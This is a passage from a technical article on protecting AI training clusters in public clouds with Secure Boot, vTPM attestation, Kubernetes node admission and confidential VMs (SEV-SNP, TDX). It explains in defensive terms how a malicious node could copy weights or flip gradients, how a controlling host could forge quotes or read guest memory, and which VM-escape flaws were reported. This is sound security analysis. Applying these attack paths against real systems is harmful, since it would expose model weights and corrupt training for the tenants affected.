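| NVIDIA driver from another source on Ubuntu | Can stay on if the tenant adds a Machine Owner Key |
| CUDA driver on other Linux distributions | Off |
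| GRID driver | Off |

A Machine Owner Key is a signing key that the machine's owner adds to shim's list of accepted keys. Adding one normally involves confirming it on the console during a restart, which would be impractical on hundreds of nodes. Microsoft's *Install NVIDIA GPU drivers on N-series VMs running Linux* recommends Ubuntu's own driver packages, which don't need such a key. Azure's GPU driver extension, which installs drivers automatically, doesn't support Secure Boot, according to Microsoft.

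### Training with Secure Boot off

Microsoft's rules require tenants that train on Red Hat Enterprise Linux in Azure to turn off Secure Boot. The protection they lose depends on when an attack happens.

If an intruder replaces the boot loader with an unsigned one, the firmware runs it, but PCR 4 still records the change, so a verifier can withhold the node's keys.

The intruder might instead gain root access after the node boots and try to load a malicious kernel module. A kernel that requires signed modules rejects it. If the tenant has turned that requirement off along with Secure Boot, the module loads without changing the boot PCRs. Attestation therefore can't replace this part of Secure Boot's protection.

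Azure's built-in attestation fails whenever Secure Boot is off, so a tenant needs its own verifier to check GPU nodes that run without Secure Boot. That verifier has to accept a PCR 7 value that shows Secure Boot was off.

### What the boot measurement covers

Most of a training node's software starts after the kernel. Engineers usually package the training program and its libraries in a container, which the node downloads after booting. The node then loads a dataset and, when resuming a run, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state).

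| Part of the training system | In the usual boot PCRs? | What else can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader and kernel | Yes | |
| Kernel command line | Yes, in PCR 8 or PCR 12 | |
| GPU driver in a separate file | Not on an ordinary Linux image | A measured read-only image |
| Container and training code | No | The same image, or a hash check by a program in it |
| Dataset and checkpoints | No | Hashes or signatures that a measured program checks |
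| GPU firmware | No | Evidence signed by the GPU, on models that support it |
| Network card firmware and switches | No | The provider's own controls |

The hardware in the last two rows makes up much of a training machine. Google Cloud lists eight GPUs and ten network cards in each A4 node. An A4X node has four GPUs and six network cards, and NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips connect 18 of these nodes into one group of 72 GPUs. The nodes' vTPMs can produce 18 separate quotes, but none of them covers the switch chips that carry data between the GPUs.

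The PC standard allows measurements of add-in cards in PCRs 2 and 3, but neither Google's integrity monitoring on Linux nor AWS's recommended policies use those registers. A training node with altered network card firmware could therefore pass either check.

### Extending the measurement to the training code

In a measured read-only image, such as an AWS attestable AMI, PCR 4 covers the whole root file system, so a tenant can put the GPU driver in the image and know which version each node has. This works even with Secure Boot off. The tenant can also include the container software and the training program.

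Engineers may change the training code several times a day, however, and would then need a new image each time. A more practical arrangement is to put a small launcher in the image and keep the training container outside it. The launcher works as follows:

1. It downloads the container and a list of approved container hashes that the tenant has signed.
2. It checks the list's signature with a public key stored in the read-only image.
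3. It hashes the container and starts it only if the hash is on the list.

PCR 4 identifies the launcher and its public key, so the verifier can determine which rule the node will apply to containers. The verifier can tell which approved container is running only if the launcher also extends the container's hash into a spare PCR. The tenant also has to prevent people from starting containers without the launcher, for example by removing remote login.

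The same method works for a fixed dataset, but not for checkpoints, because nobody can calculate a checkpoint's hash before the training run produces it. Instead, a node can sign each checkpoint with a key that the verifier releases only to attested nodes. Another node can then check the signature before resuming training. A valid signature shows that the checkpoint came from a holder of the key, but an attacker who takes over an attested node could still sign a malicious checkpoint.

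### From one node to 128

A job on 128 A4 nodes uses 1,024 GPUs. If all the nodes boot the same image, the tenant needs only one set of reference measurements for the loader and kernel, but it has to check a separate quote from each node because a sample could miss a malicious one. If one of the 128 nodes is malicious and the tenant checks 16 chosen at random, the chance of finding it is 12.5%.

False alarms also add up. If 1% of honest nodes fail attestation at each start, perhaps because a network request times out, the chance that all 128 pass is:

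```
0.99^128 = 0.28
```

At least one honest node would then fail in about 72% of starts, assuming the failures are independent. Someone under pressure to start an expensive run may be tempted to skip the check. To avoid this, the tenant should retry failed requests automatically and keep a few spare nodes, but never admit a node just because the verifier didn't respond.

The tenant can make attestation a condition for joining the cluster:

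1. The node boots an image that contains no storage keys or cluster credentials.
2. A program on the node generates a key pair and gets a nonce from the verifier.
3. The program hashes the nonce together with its public key, and requests a quote that contains this hash in place of the nonce. On AWS, it can put both values in the attestation document instead.
4. The verifier checks the evidence and confirms that the node is one of the instances the tenant created for this job.
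5. The verifier issues a short-lived certificate for the node's public key and sends the storage key encrypted to that same key.
6. The job's coordinator adds the node to the list of members, and the other nodes accept its connections.

Step 3 ties the public key to the quote. Without it, an intruder could send a clean node's quote with their own public key, and the verifier would encrypt the storage key for the intruder.

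The certificate has to expire because a node may restart with different software. Replacement nodes, including those the cluster adds automatically, must go through the same steps.

A certificate is only useful on connections that check it. Training nodes often exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly, normally without checking a certificate for each transfer. The tenant therefore has to leave unattested nodes off the member list and also use network rules to keep them away from the job's RDMA traffic.

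### What one unattested node can do

Suppose a cluster admits 127 attested nodes and one unattested node that an intruder controls. In data parallelism, the simplest form of distributed training, every node has a full copy of the weights and processes a different part of each batch. The intruder can therefore copy the weights as soon as the node receives them. Protecting the storage key does not prevent this, because the other nodes have already decrypted the weights and shared them.

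Some training methods divide the model's weights among the nodes. If a node handles only a few layers, an intruder on that node may get only those layers. But some methods divide the weights for storage and then reassemble each layer on every node during each training step, so the intruder could still collect the whole model.

The intruder can also change what the model learns. Each node calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight, and the cluster averages the gradients before updating the weights. Take one weight for which all 127 honest nodes calculate a gradient of 0.10, while the malicious node sends −25.5:

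```
(127 × 0.10 − 25.5) / 128 = −0.10
```

The average now has the opposite sign, so the update moves the weight in the wrong direction. All 128 nodes use the same average, so their copies of the model still match, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Training programs often limit the size of the averaged gradient to prevent sudden jumps. That would make this update smaller but wouldn't correct its direction. Checking each node's gradient for extreme values before averaging would catch this crude attack, but an intruder could instead make smaller changes over many steps. In some averaging methods, nodes pass partial sums to one another, so a malicious node could also alter other nodes' contributions.

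The 127 uncompromised nodes still pass attestation because their boot software hasn't changed. The next checkpoint contains the altered weights, and an uncompromised node would sign it as genuine.

After removing the malicious node, the tenant still has to return to a checkpoint from before that node joined, replace any keys the node received, and repeat the lost training, but it can't take back the copied weights.

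### What managed Kubernetes services offer

Many tenants manage their nodes with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines. Its control plane tracks the nodes and decides where each container runs. A program called the kubelet connects each node to the control plane. In a managed service, the provider runs the control plane.

Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) has the closest thing to built-in admission by attestation. Google Cloud's *Exploring container security* traces the feature, Shielded GKE Nodes, to a real attack, in which a security researcher exploited the way new nodes get their credentials and gained full access to a cluster. A new node has a temporary credential that lets it request a certificate. With Shielded GKE Nodes, a stolen copy of this credential isn't enough, because the request also has to contain an attestation from the node's vTPM.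 According to Google Cloud, the control plane then verifies three things:

- The node is a virtual machine in Google's data centre.
- It belongs to the group of machines that Google created for the cluster.
- The certificate is for the node on which the kubelet is running.

Shielded GKE Nodes is on by default. Trend Micro notes that nodes created outside the cluster's node pools (groups of nodes with the same settings) can't join the cluster.

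These checks establish the node's identity but don't compare its PCRs with values chosen by the tenant. A node with an altered kernel might therefore still get a certificate if it is in the right group. Integrity monitoring could report the change, but it is a separate setting. Secure Boot is off by default on node pools.

GKE's GPU nodes also have weaker default protection than its other nodes. Google's Container-Optimized OS normally blocks kernel modules from outside its root file system, but Google Cloud's *Configure secure kernel module loading* explains that GKE turns off this protection on GPU nodes so they can load NVIDIA's driver. By default, these nodes accept any module, signed or unsigned. Turning on Secure Boot doesn't change this on Container-Optimized OS, but it blocks unsigned modules on Ubuntu nodes.

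In February 2026, Google Cloud described its option to require signed kernel modules as available only on nodes with ordinary processors or Google's own AI chips. By August, the option also covered GPU nodes running GKE version 1.36.0-gke.1585000 or later. It accepts only modules signed by Google, so it doesn't suit a tenant that builds its own driver.

A node can also be a security risk after it has joined the cluster. Google Cloud's *Prevent node self-registration in GKE clusters* describes a flaw (CVE-2025-5187) that let someone on a node delete its entry in the control plane and register a compromised node. Newer GKE versions have an option that allows only the control plane to create these entries.

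Azure Kubernetes Service offers Trusted Launch for node pools, but Microsoft says tenants who want Secure Boot must skip the automatic GPU driver installation, so they have to install a signed driver themselves. They could use NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages drivers on Kubernetes nodes. NVIDIA's *Installing Precompiled and Canonical Signed Drivers on Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04* describes a suitable setting but lists only driver versions up to 515. Google recommends version 580 for its current training machines, so tenants would have to confirm that a signed version exists for their GPUs.

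Azure doesn't support Trusted Launch on Arm node pools. On other pools, a tenant can restrict containers to nodes with the label `TrustedLaunch`. The label describes the node's configuration and doesn't show that the node has passed attestation.

A tenant on either service can add its own check with a Kubernetes taint, a mark that keeps ordinary containers off a node. Every new node starts with the taint, and the tenant's verifier removes it after the node passes attestation. The verifier should also withhold the storage key until then, because an intruder with root access to the node can run programs without Kubernetes. On AWS, a KMS policy can withhold the key in the same way, whichever system manages the containers.

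## What the attestation proves when the provider controls the hypervisor

When a training node's quote passes verification, the tenant's verifier sends the node a storage key. The tenant is inferring from the quote that the node booted the tenant's image and that nobody else can read the data the key unlocks. Most of that inference depends on the host, whose software the provider writes and runs.

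### From the signature to the image

Each conclusion in this table builds on the one above it.

| The tenant concludes that | Reason | Still holds if the host is dishonest or compromised? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular key signed these PCR values and this nonce | The signature is valid | Yes |
| The key belongs to this node's vTPM | The provider certified the key, or returned it through its API | No |
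| The vTPM held these PCR values | A TPM signs only the values it holds | No |
| This guest booted the tenant's image | The firmware and boot loader measured what they ran | No |
| Only that image can use the secrets the node receives | The hypervisor keeps everyone else out of the guest's memory | No |

Only the signature check rests on mathematics alone. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key, but the host has that key. On AWS, the second conclusion concerns the hypervisor's signing key instead of the vTPM's.

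Like a chip maker, a cloud provider certifies its own TPMs, but it also operates the servers that contain them, which a chip maker normally doesn't. The provider wrote the program that is supposed to sign only the values in the vTPM's registers, and someone who controls the host can replace that program or edit its memory. The provider also supplies the guest's firmware, and PCR 0 gives the tenant at most a version number for it.

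Some invented numbers show how much a valid quote is worth. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has altered a node's boot software on an honest host. It puts the chance that someone controls the host and can make the node pass regardless at 0.01%, and it assumes that the two never happen together. Altered boot software on an honest host fails the check, while a node on a controlled host passes. The chance that something is wrong with the node is then:

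```
before the check:   1% + 0.01%           = 1.01%
after a pass:       0.01% / (100% − 1%)  ≈ 0.0101%
```

The check has made the node about a hundred times safer, entirely by ruling out altered boot software. It hasn't reduced the risk from the host, because a forging host would return the same answer as an honest one, even if the tenant asked for a new quote every hour. To lower the remaining 0.01% risk, the tenant needs other evidence, such as how the provider runs its hosts.

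### What control of the host allows

Someone who controls the host can make a node pass attestation while it runs unapproved software. The vTPM receives its measurements as commands, so host software can send it the digests of the approved kernel while the guest runs a different one. Altered guest firmware could do the same, or the attacker could sign chosen PCR values with the vTPM's key. The event log would match the quote, because the attacker would fill it with the same digests.

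A provider that controls the hypervisor can read the guest's memory after an honest boot more easily than it can forge the attestation. *Breaking Isolation* (2025), a study of attacks on hypervisors, points out that a hypervisor restricts a guest's access to host memory but can freely access the guest's memory. Ordinary functions depend on this access. To suspend a guest, for example, the host has to write out all of the guest's memory.

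The attacker therefore lets the node boot the approved image, pass attestation and receive its storage key. The verifier encrypted that key to the node's public key, but the matching private key is in guest memory, so the attacker can copy the private key and decrypt the storage key. Later the attacker can copy the weights as they pass through memory, or change the training program while it runs, and the PCRs will still hold their boot values. Removing SSH and making the disk read-only doesn't help, because the attacker never logs in or accesses the disk. In data-parallel training, the attacker needs only one such host to get the whole model.

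An attacker who controls the host also controls the vTPM's saved state and can copy it or roll it back. This undermines sealing, because with a copy of the state and the node's event log, the attacker can extend the expected digests into the copied vTPM and use it to unseal the disk key without booting the node.

### A statement signed by the provider

The verifier receives a statement, signed by the provider, that a certain instance booted a certain image. The tenant can trust that statement only as far as it can trust the provider's honesty and the security of the provider's hosts.

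AWS describes EC2 instance attestation as a way to "cryptographically prove to any party" that an instance runs only trusted software, drivers and boot processes. AWS is more careful in its instructions for checking the attestation document, which place the root of trust within its own Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its instances.

Whether the claim holds depends on whom the party distrusts. Suppose a model's owner lets a customer run the model on the customer's AWS instance, and worries that the customer will copy the weights. The customer can't alter AWS's hypervisor or obtain its signing key. An attestation document with the right PCR values is therefore good evidence that the customer booted the approved image, and anyone with AWS's published root certificate can check its signature.

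Suppose the owner of the weights competes with Amazon in AI and worries that Amazon will copy them. The attestation document is no evidence about that, since AWS could produce it whether or not it was reading the instance's memory. Moving the keys from KMS to a server outside AWS wouldn't change this. The document proves at least what the instance booted, but only to a party that trusts AWS.

AWS draws a similar distinction between two kinds of confidential computing, which it defines as using hardware to protect data during processing. The first kind, which AWS calls more important, protects customers from the cloud's operator. The second protects parts of a customer's system from each other, or parties who share a system from each other. Instance attestation provides evidence for the second kind, but AWS asks customers to rely on the design of the Nitro System for the first.

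The same division runs through the list of people a tenant might worry about:

| Adversary | What a matching attestation establishes | What the tenant still has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A bootkit in the guest | The expected boot loader and kernel ran | Other defences against malware that arrives after boot |
| The tenant's own administrators | The node booted an approved image, which may leave out remote login | Separate control of the image build, the reference measurements and the key policy |
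| Another tenant | The evidence comes from the tenant's node and not from a stranger's instance | The hypervisor's isolation between guests |
| One provider employee | Nothing about whether the employee has reached the host | The provider's access controls, code review and logs |
| A compromised hypervisor | Nothing | The provider's ability to prevent, find and repair the compromise |
| The provider under a legal order | Nothing | The law, and the provider's willingness to contest the order |

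The upper half of the table covers many of the things that can go wrong on a rented cluster, and attestation helps protect a tenant from them if the tenant trusts its provider. The tenant learns nothing from attestation about the cases in the lower half.

A company acting under a court order can change the internal controls that an employee acting alone would have to get around. It could build a hypervisor version that copies the memory of one customer's instances, then review, sign and deploy it through the normal process, passing every internal check. Countries differ on whether a court could demand this, but the tenant's attestation results would look the same if one did.

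### How the providers control their hosts

The providers answer that they have made their hosts very hard to tamper with, even for their own staff. If they are right, a host is unlikely to be compromised, and it matters less that attestation can't reduce that risk.

According to SecurityWeek, Google requires signatures on each server's BIOS, boot loader, kernel and base operating system image. A second engineer must also review and approve all code before it runs in production. Host boot checks start from Titan, Google's own security chip. When Google introduced Shielded VM, it said it would be able to extend this chain from hardware "all the way to vTPM".

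These measures make two attacks harder. If an intruder changes the hypervisor on a server's disk, the server should reject it at boot, and an engineer who wants to add a back door has to get it past a colleague. But the tenant can't check any of this from its quote, which contains the guest's registers and no measurement of the host. Google decides which host software is acceptable, signs it and verifies the signature.

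In its design paper for the Nitro System, AWS writes that no person or system has any way to log in to a host, read an instance's memory or access customer data on encrypted volumes. It says that staff who maintain a server, including those with the highest privileges, can use only a limited set of administrative APIs, which it authenticates and logs, and that none of these APIs exposes customer data.

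The hardware makes this more plausible than it would be on an ordinary server. AWS's Nitro cards, which have their own processors, handle storage, networking and system control, so the hypervisor on the main processor does little. Wilson (2026) writes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that this hypervisor has no shell, SSH or other interactive access. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that, in production, the system's components never start outbound connections. They wait for commands through defined APIs, and both sides check the parameters. It would therefore be hard for a malicious program on the host to send out stolen data through an ordinary channel.

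AWS has extended the claim to the hardware used for training. A company statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024) covers data that customers send to GPUs and other accelerators, and names P5 instances among others.

Wilson, an AWS engineer, notes that AWS's restrictions on operator access are also legally binding because they are in its Service Terms. This gives AWS a reason to comply and gives a tenant a claim if it doesn't. But the tenant would first have to discover the breach, and a host can copy a guest's memory without leaving a trace inside the guest. Damages wouldn't undo the copying of model weights, and a contract with a customer doesn't generally excuse a company from obeying a valid court order.

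### What the outside reviewers examined

AWS hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the Nitro design in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the resulting report, assessed seven claims:

1. AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to a host.
2. No administrative API can access customer content on a host.
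3. Employees have no mechanism for accessing customer content in instance storage or on encrypted volumes.
4. Employees have no mechanism for accessing encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs access to them.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software that arrives through an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

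The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. They found that operators could interact with hosts only through the APIs, and that other employees couldn't use them. An operator's access token expires quickly and works only on the resources listed in it, and quotas limit how many systems one misused account can affect. On the last claim, they judged that the development process would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorized functions.

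This is useful evidence about what a lone employee can do, but much weaker evidence about whether the hypervisor works as designed, because Redford and Kuan did not evaluate the hypervisor. They also excluded the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, physical security and EC2's wider management services. They interviewed AWS's engineers and read documents that AWS supplied, some of which they could view only on an AWS system. They did not do hands-on testing or review the implementation in detail, and they state that they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the system matches its design.

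The reviewers' report also gives no assurance about later changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or because a policy requires them, so it doesn't cover changes made under a legal order. The reviewers rely partly on incentives, arguing that AWS's staff have no business reason to want access to customer data and that the company has good reason to prevent it. This is a fair argument against a voluntary back door, but a court order would change the incentives.

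According to Wilson's presentation, the review affirmed all of the Nitro System's security claims. It affirmed only the seven claims, and only as claims about a design. The review left out the hypervisor, which is a serious omission for a tenant that uses attestation because the hypervisor now signs the attestation documents. AWS added that function more than two years after the review, so NCC Group can't have examined it.

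AWS has since partly filled this gap with a mathematical proof. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to guests' memory, processor registers and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. AWS's engineers proved that the component prevents a guest's private data from being read or changed without authorization, and that its code meets its specification. According to Wilson, the machine-checked proof is 330,000 lines long.

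A proof of this kind covers every possible input, not just the cases someone tested. This one applies to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the compiler and the hardware are correct. Wilson's slides describe isolation across all AWS workloads, but Saidi announced the component only for instances with Graviton5, AWS's own Arm processor. None of the AWS training machines that support NitroTPM uses that processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, which would address the main complaint about the 2023 review.

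Even then, the proof would cover only the source code. A tenant would also need evidence that its host was running a build of that code, which a NitroTPM attestation document doesn't provide because it contains no measurement of the hypervisor.

### When isolation between guests fails

An honest provider can still lose control of a host to another customer. In a virtual machine escape, an attacker in one guest exploits a flaw in the host's software to take over the host, gaining everything described above, including access to the other guests' vTPMs. Some processor flaws allow a weaker attack, in which one guest can read another's data but not change it. Researchers reported both kinds of attack in 2025 and 2026.

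*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence about public clouds. The researchers rented ordinary virtual machines from Google Cloud and AWS and tried to read data from other virtual machines on the same physical server. The servers had older Intel processors with a flaw that had been known since January 2018 and that the providers had mitigated in software. The researchers combined this flaw with a second weakness that people had considered harmless by itself.

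On Google Cloud, the attack recovered the private key of a web server in another guest. This took 15 hours on average and required no inside knowledge of the host or the victim. VUSec, the researchers' group, adds that the attack could also reveal which other customers were on the server and what programs they were running. On AWS, the same method leaked only harmless data from the host, because AWS's hypervisor removes guests' sensitive data from its own address space.

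The researchers had both companies' permission and attacked only their own guests, on servers reserved for them. Google and AWS confirmed that shared servers use the same hardware and software. Both also reported that their monitoring had not detected the attempts, even though the researchers had told them in advance which instances they would target and when.

The researchers notified both providers in May 2025 and published the problem that August. Both providers deployed a Linux patch that removes the second weakness, and Google added a broader defence that keeps more data out of an attacker's reach. Google also paid over $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had given. Saidi told AWS customers in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that their guests' data was not at risk and that they didn't need to do anything, which agrees with the researchers' findings.

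Newer processors have also had leaks. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tested processors directly for leaks across the boundaries between programs, kernels and guests. The researchers found four new leaks in 304 test campaigns, which took 88 machine-days. One let a guest on an AMD Zen 4 processor learn about the contents of another guest's memory. This was a laboratory result, so it doesn't show that anyone could have used the leak in a particular cloud.

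In July 2026, researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw that allows a full escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux and used by many clouds. The flaw had been in Linux for 16 years, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. The attacker needs root access in their own guest, which cloud customers normally have, and a host that lets guests run their own virtual machines. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* warns that the attacker can then take over or crash every guest on the host. The published demonstration only crashed the host, and UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks outside the laboratory as of 8 July.

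A second escape, PwnEscape, followed in October. Researchers at the security company pwn.ai found the flaw, which was in the host's Linux networking code, through a bug bounty run by the web hosting company Vercel. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that they leaked host memory on Vercel's production systems but took complete control only of their own laboratory machines. They found the flaw in three days, using an AI model that cost them less than $700 to run.

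Vercel rents bare-metal servers from AWS and runs KVM on them itself, as Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* explains, so the leak came from Vercel's hypervisor, not AWS's. AWS said its own EC2 instances were unaffected. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that in the laboratory takeover, Firecracker, the program that managed the guest, ran without the restrictions it should have in production. The attack might therefore have achieved less on a properly configured host.

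The evidence on AWS is fairly encouraging. The Rain researchers attacked AWS's production hosts, a kind of test that NCC Group's review left out, and got no guest data. However, they tried only one type of attack on one type of instance. The Google result is harder to dismiss as evidence about providers in general, because the attack needed only an ordinary customer account and nobody at Google noticed it. None of these researchers reported forging an attestation, but an attacker who can read the storage key from a node's memory does not need to forge one.

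Large training nodes are less exposed than most instances to attacks from other customers' virtual machines, because a node with eight GPUs usually takes up the whole server. Current training machines also have newer processors than the ones in the Rain attack. The tenant's smaller machines are a weaker point, because its verifier, key server and image build system may well run on ordinary shared hosts. An attacker who reads a storage key or a signing key from one of them does not need to attack the training nodes. The tenant can put these smaller machines on servers reserved for it, as the Rain researchers did for their tests, or run them outside the cloud.

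The tenant can't patch the host either. Ubuntu says the Januscape fix must be applied to the hypervisor's kernel, and fixing PwnEscape also requires a patched host kernel and a restart. Among smaller hosting companies, Netcup began restarting its servers in October, while Hetzner first installed a temporary filter, according to Clubic. A guest has the same boot measurements on a patched host as on an unpatched one, so its quotes don't reveal whether the host is patched. The tenant has to trust the provider's security bulletins for that information.

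## Confidential VMs: evidence signed by the processor

A confidential VM is a guest whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the hypervisor. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both can produce a hardware report, a signed statement of what the processor loaded into the guest at launch. The signing key's certificate leads back to AMD or Intel instead of the cloud provider, so the report can be reliable even if the hypervisor isn't.

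A tenant usually still needs a vTPM to learn which kernel the guest booted. If that vTPM is a program on the host, the provider can forge its quotes as easily as before.

### How the processor shuts out the hypervisor

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design that treats the hypervisor as an adversary. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates an encryption key for each guest and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts the guest's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor can still copy the guest's memory, but it gets only ciphertext. When the guest pauses, the processor also encrypts the guest's registers before the hypervisor runs.

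Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. The hypervisor decides which physical page of memory holds each page of the guest's memory, so it could swap in an old copy of a page without being able to read it. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a Reverse Map Table, which records which guest owns each physical page, at what guest address the page belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. Suppose a training node keeps its storage key at guest address A, and the hypervisor wants to replace that page:

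1. The table shows that physical page X belongs to this guest at address A and that the guest has accepted it.
2. The hypervisor assigns another physical page, Y, to address A. The only instruction that lets it do so always marks the page as not accepted.
3. The hypervisor changes its own page tables so that address A leads to Y.
4. The guest reads address A. The processor looks up Y in the table, finds that the guest hasn't accepted it, and raises an exception inside the guest.
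5. The guest's kernel accepted a page for address A long ago, so the exception means that someone has swapped the page. The kernel should stop the guest. If it accepted Y instead, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y from then on.

AMD built these protections up over several processor generations, and some clouds still offer the older ones:

| What a hostile hypervisor might do | SEV | SEV-ES | SEV-SNP |
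|---|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read the guest's registers | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replay, move or corrupt memory | Possible | Possible | Blocked |

Disk and network traffic still passes through memory pages that the guest leaves unencrypted, because devices normally can't use the guest's key, so the tenant has to encrypt its disks and connections in software.

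TDX achieves much the same result in a different way. An Intel-signed software module runs between the hypervisor and the guest and manages the page tables for the guest's private memory. Asad and colleagues write that the competing designs differ mostly in naming and firmware interfaces.

### What the hardware report contains

As the AMD Secure Processor loads the guest's first pages, it hashes each one together with the previous result:

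```
digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old, page hash, address, type, permissions)
```

This works like extending a PCR, except that the processor computes the value before any guest code runs. The value therefore covers the provider's firmware, which nothing measures on an ordinary virtual machine.

The launch measurement covers only what the processor loads at the start. That can include the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line if the hypervisor passes them in directly. On a cloud instance that boots from a disk, the launch measurement normally covers the firmware, and the PCRs cover the kernel.

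The report also contains the guest's policy (including whether the hypervisor may debug the guest), the versions of the processor's firmware, and 64 bytes that the guest chooses, which can hold a verifier's nonce or the hash of a public key. SEV-SNP divides each guest into four privilege levels, with level 0 the highest, and the report shows which level requested it.

The tenant can also sign a file called an identity block that contains the expected measurement, and the AMD Secure Processor aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs. Without an identity block, a modified guest runs until a verifier rejects its report. The hypervisor has to pass the block to the processor, so the tenant can use it only where the provider supports it.

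On Intel processors, a protected program called a quoting enclave signs the report. A second enclave holds a key that Intel has certified, the Provisioning Certification Key, and uses it to certify the quoting enclave's signing key.

### From AMD's certificate to the PCRs on Azure

Azure puts a confidential VM's vTPM inside the guest's protected memory. The vTPM runs in a paravisor, a Microsoft program that runs beneath the guest's operating system. According to Microsoft, the hardware report covers the paravisor and the UEFI firmware, while the vTPM's quote covers the operating system. The vTPM's public attestation key links the report and the quote.

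The node stores the hardware report at index 0x01400001 in the vTPM's permanent memory. The stored record begins with a 32-byte header, followed by the report (1,184 bytes on AMD) and a list of claims in JSON format. One of the claims, `HCLAkPub`, is the public attestation key. A tenant's own verifier could check an AMD node like this:

1. It compares AMD's root certificate with a copy it stored in advance, then follows the chain to the certificate of the individual processor. It also checks AMD's revocation list.
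2. It uses the processor's certificate to check the hardware report's signature.
3. It compares the launch measurement with the expected value for the paravisor and firmware. It also confirms that debugging is off, that the processor's firmware is recent enough, and that the request came from the expected privilege level.
4. It hashes the JSON claims and compares the result with the 64-byte field in the report. A match ties the attestation key in the claims to this guest.
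5. It uses that key to check the signature on the TPM quote, and checks the nonce.
6. It recomputes the PCRs from the event log and compares them with the reference measurements for the tenant's image.

If someone replaces the paravisor with one that signs false PCR values, step 3 fails. If someone with root access to the guest starts a software TPM with its own key, that key won't match the claims. If the guest boots a different kernel, step 6 fails. The record's header has no such protection, so the verifier shouldn't base any decision on it.

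The claims also include the VM's unique ID and whether Secure Boot is on. The verifier should compare the ID with the list of nodes the tenant created.

Microsoft still writes the paravisor, which can read the guest's memory. If Microsoft added a back door to the paravisor under a court order, the launch measurement would change, whereas a change to an ordinary VM's host does not appear in the evidence. But every legitimate update also changes the measurement, so the tenant needs to know what is in the new version to tell an update from a back door.

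The tenant loses some of this benefit if it uses Azure Attestation to check the evidence and Azure Key Vault to release the storage key, because Microsoft could then change both the verifier's rules and the paravisor. A verifier outside Azure avoids this problem, but the vTPM's saved state may still depend on Microsoft. In 2023, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, Azure's attestation service issued the token that unlocked the state and the disk.

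### Google's confidential VMs

It is less clear where Google's confidential VMs run their vTPM. The same 2023 paper places it under the hypervisor's control on VMs that use plain SEV. Google Cloud's *Monitor Confidential VM integrity* explains what the vTPM records but not where it runs. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, June 2026) recommends keeping keys in a protected service inside an SEV-SNP guest. Kolga works on confidential computing at Google Cloud, but the recommendation doesn't establish that Google's vTPM runs that way. Until Google documents otherwise, a tenant should assume that the host runs the vTPM.

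In that case, the memory-encryption entry in PCR 0 is only the provider's claim, because host software could extend PCR 0 with the same value for an unencrypted guest.

The launch check on plain SEV has a similar weakness. The processor computes the launch measurement, but according to Google Cloud, the hypervisor's software compares it with the expected value and writes the result to the tenant's log. Google's sample log entry also shows a policy that doesn't require encrypted registers.

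On SEV-SNP and TDX, the tenant can check the hardware report itself. Besides the quote, its verifier should check:

- the certificate chain to AMD or Intel, and the report's signature
- the firmware measurement, against Google's signed launch endorsements
- the policy and the processor's firmware version
- the 64-byte field, which should contain a hash of the nonce and the node's public key

The verifier can then encrypt the storage key with that public key. This establishes that an encrypted guest running Google's firmware holds the private key, but it doesn't establish which kernel the guest booted. The measured firmware hashes the kernel correctly, but someone who controls the host can still make a vTPM on it record the approved hash in place of the real one. Putting the vTPM's attestation key in the 64-byte field wouldn't help, because the host would still have the private half.

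TDX can avoid this problem because it has four measurement registers of its own, which guest software can extend during boot and which the hardware report includes. A verifier can compare these with reference values and ignore the vTPM, provided the tenant's image extends them with the kernel and its command line. SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers, so the tenant needs either a vTPM in protected memory or a launch measurement that includes the kernel.

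### A new vTPM at every boot

Even if a vTPM is protected, a hostile host could restore an old copy of its saved state. Vikram Narayanan and colleagues at the University of Utah and IBM avoided this problem with an ephemeral vTPM, which saves no state and generates new keys each time the guest starts.

The vTPM runs in a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), a small program at privilege level 0 of an SEV-SNP guest. The firmware and operating system run with less privilege, so even the guest's kernel can't read the vTPM's memory. At startup, the vTPM creates an endorsement key and requests a hardware report with that key's hash in the 64-byte field. The report replaces the certificate that a chip maker would issue for a physical TPM.

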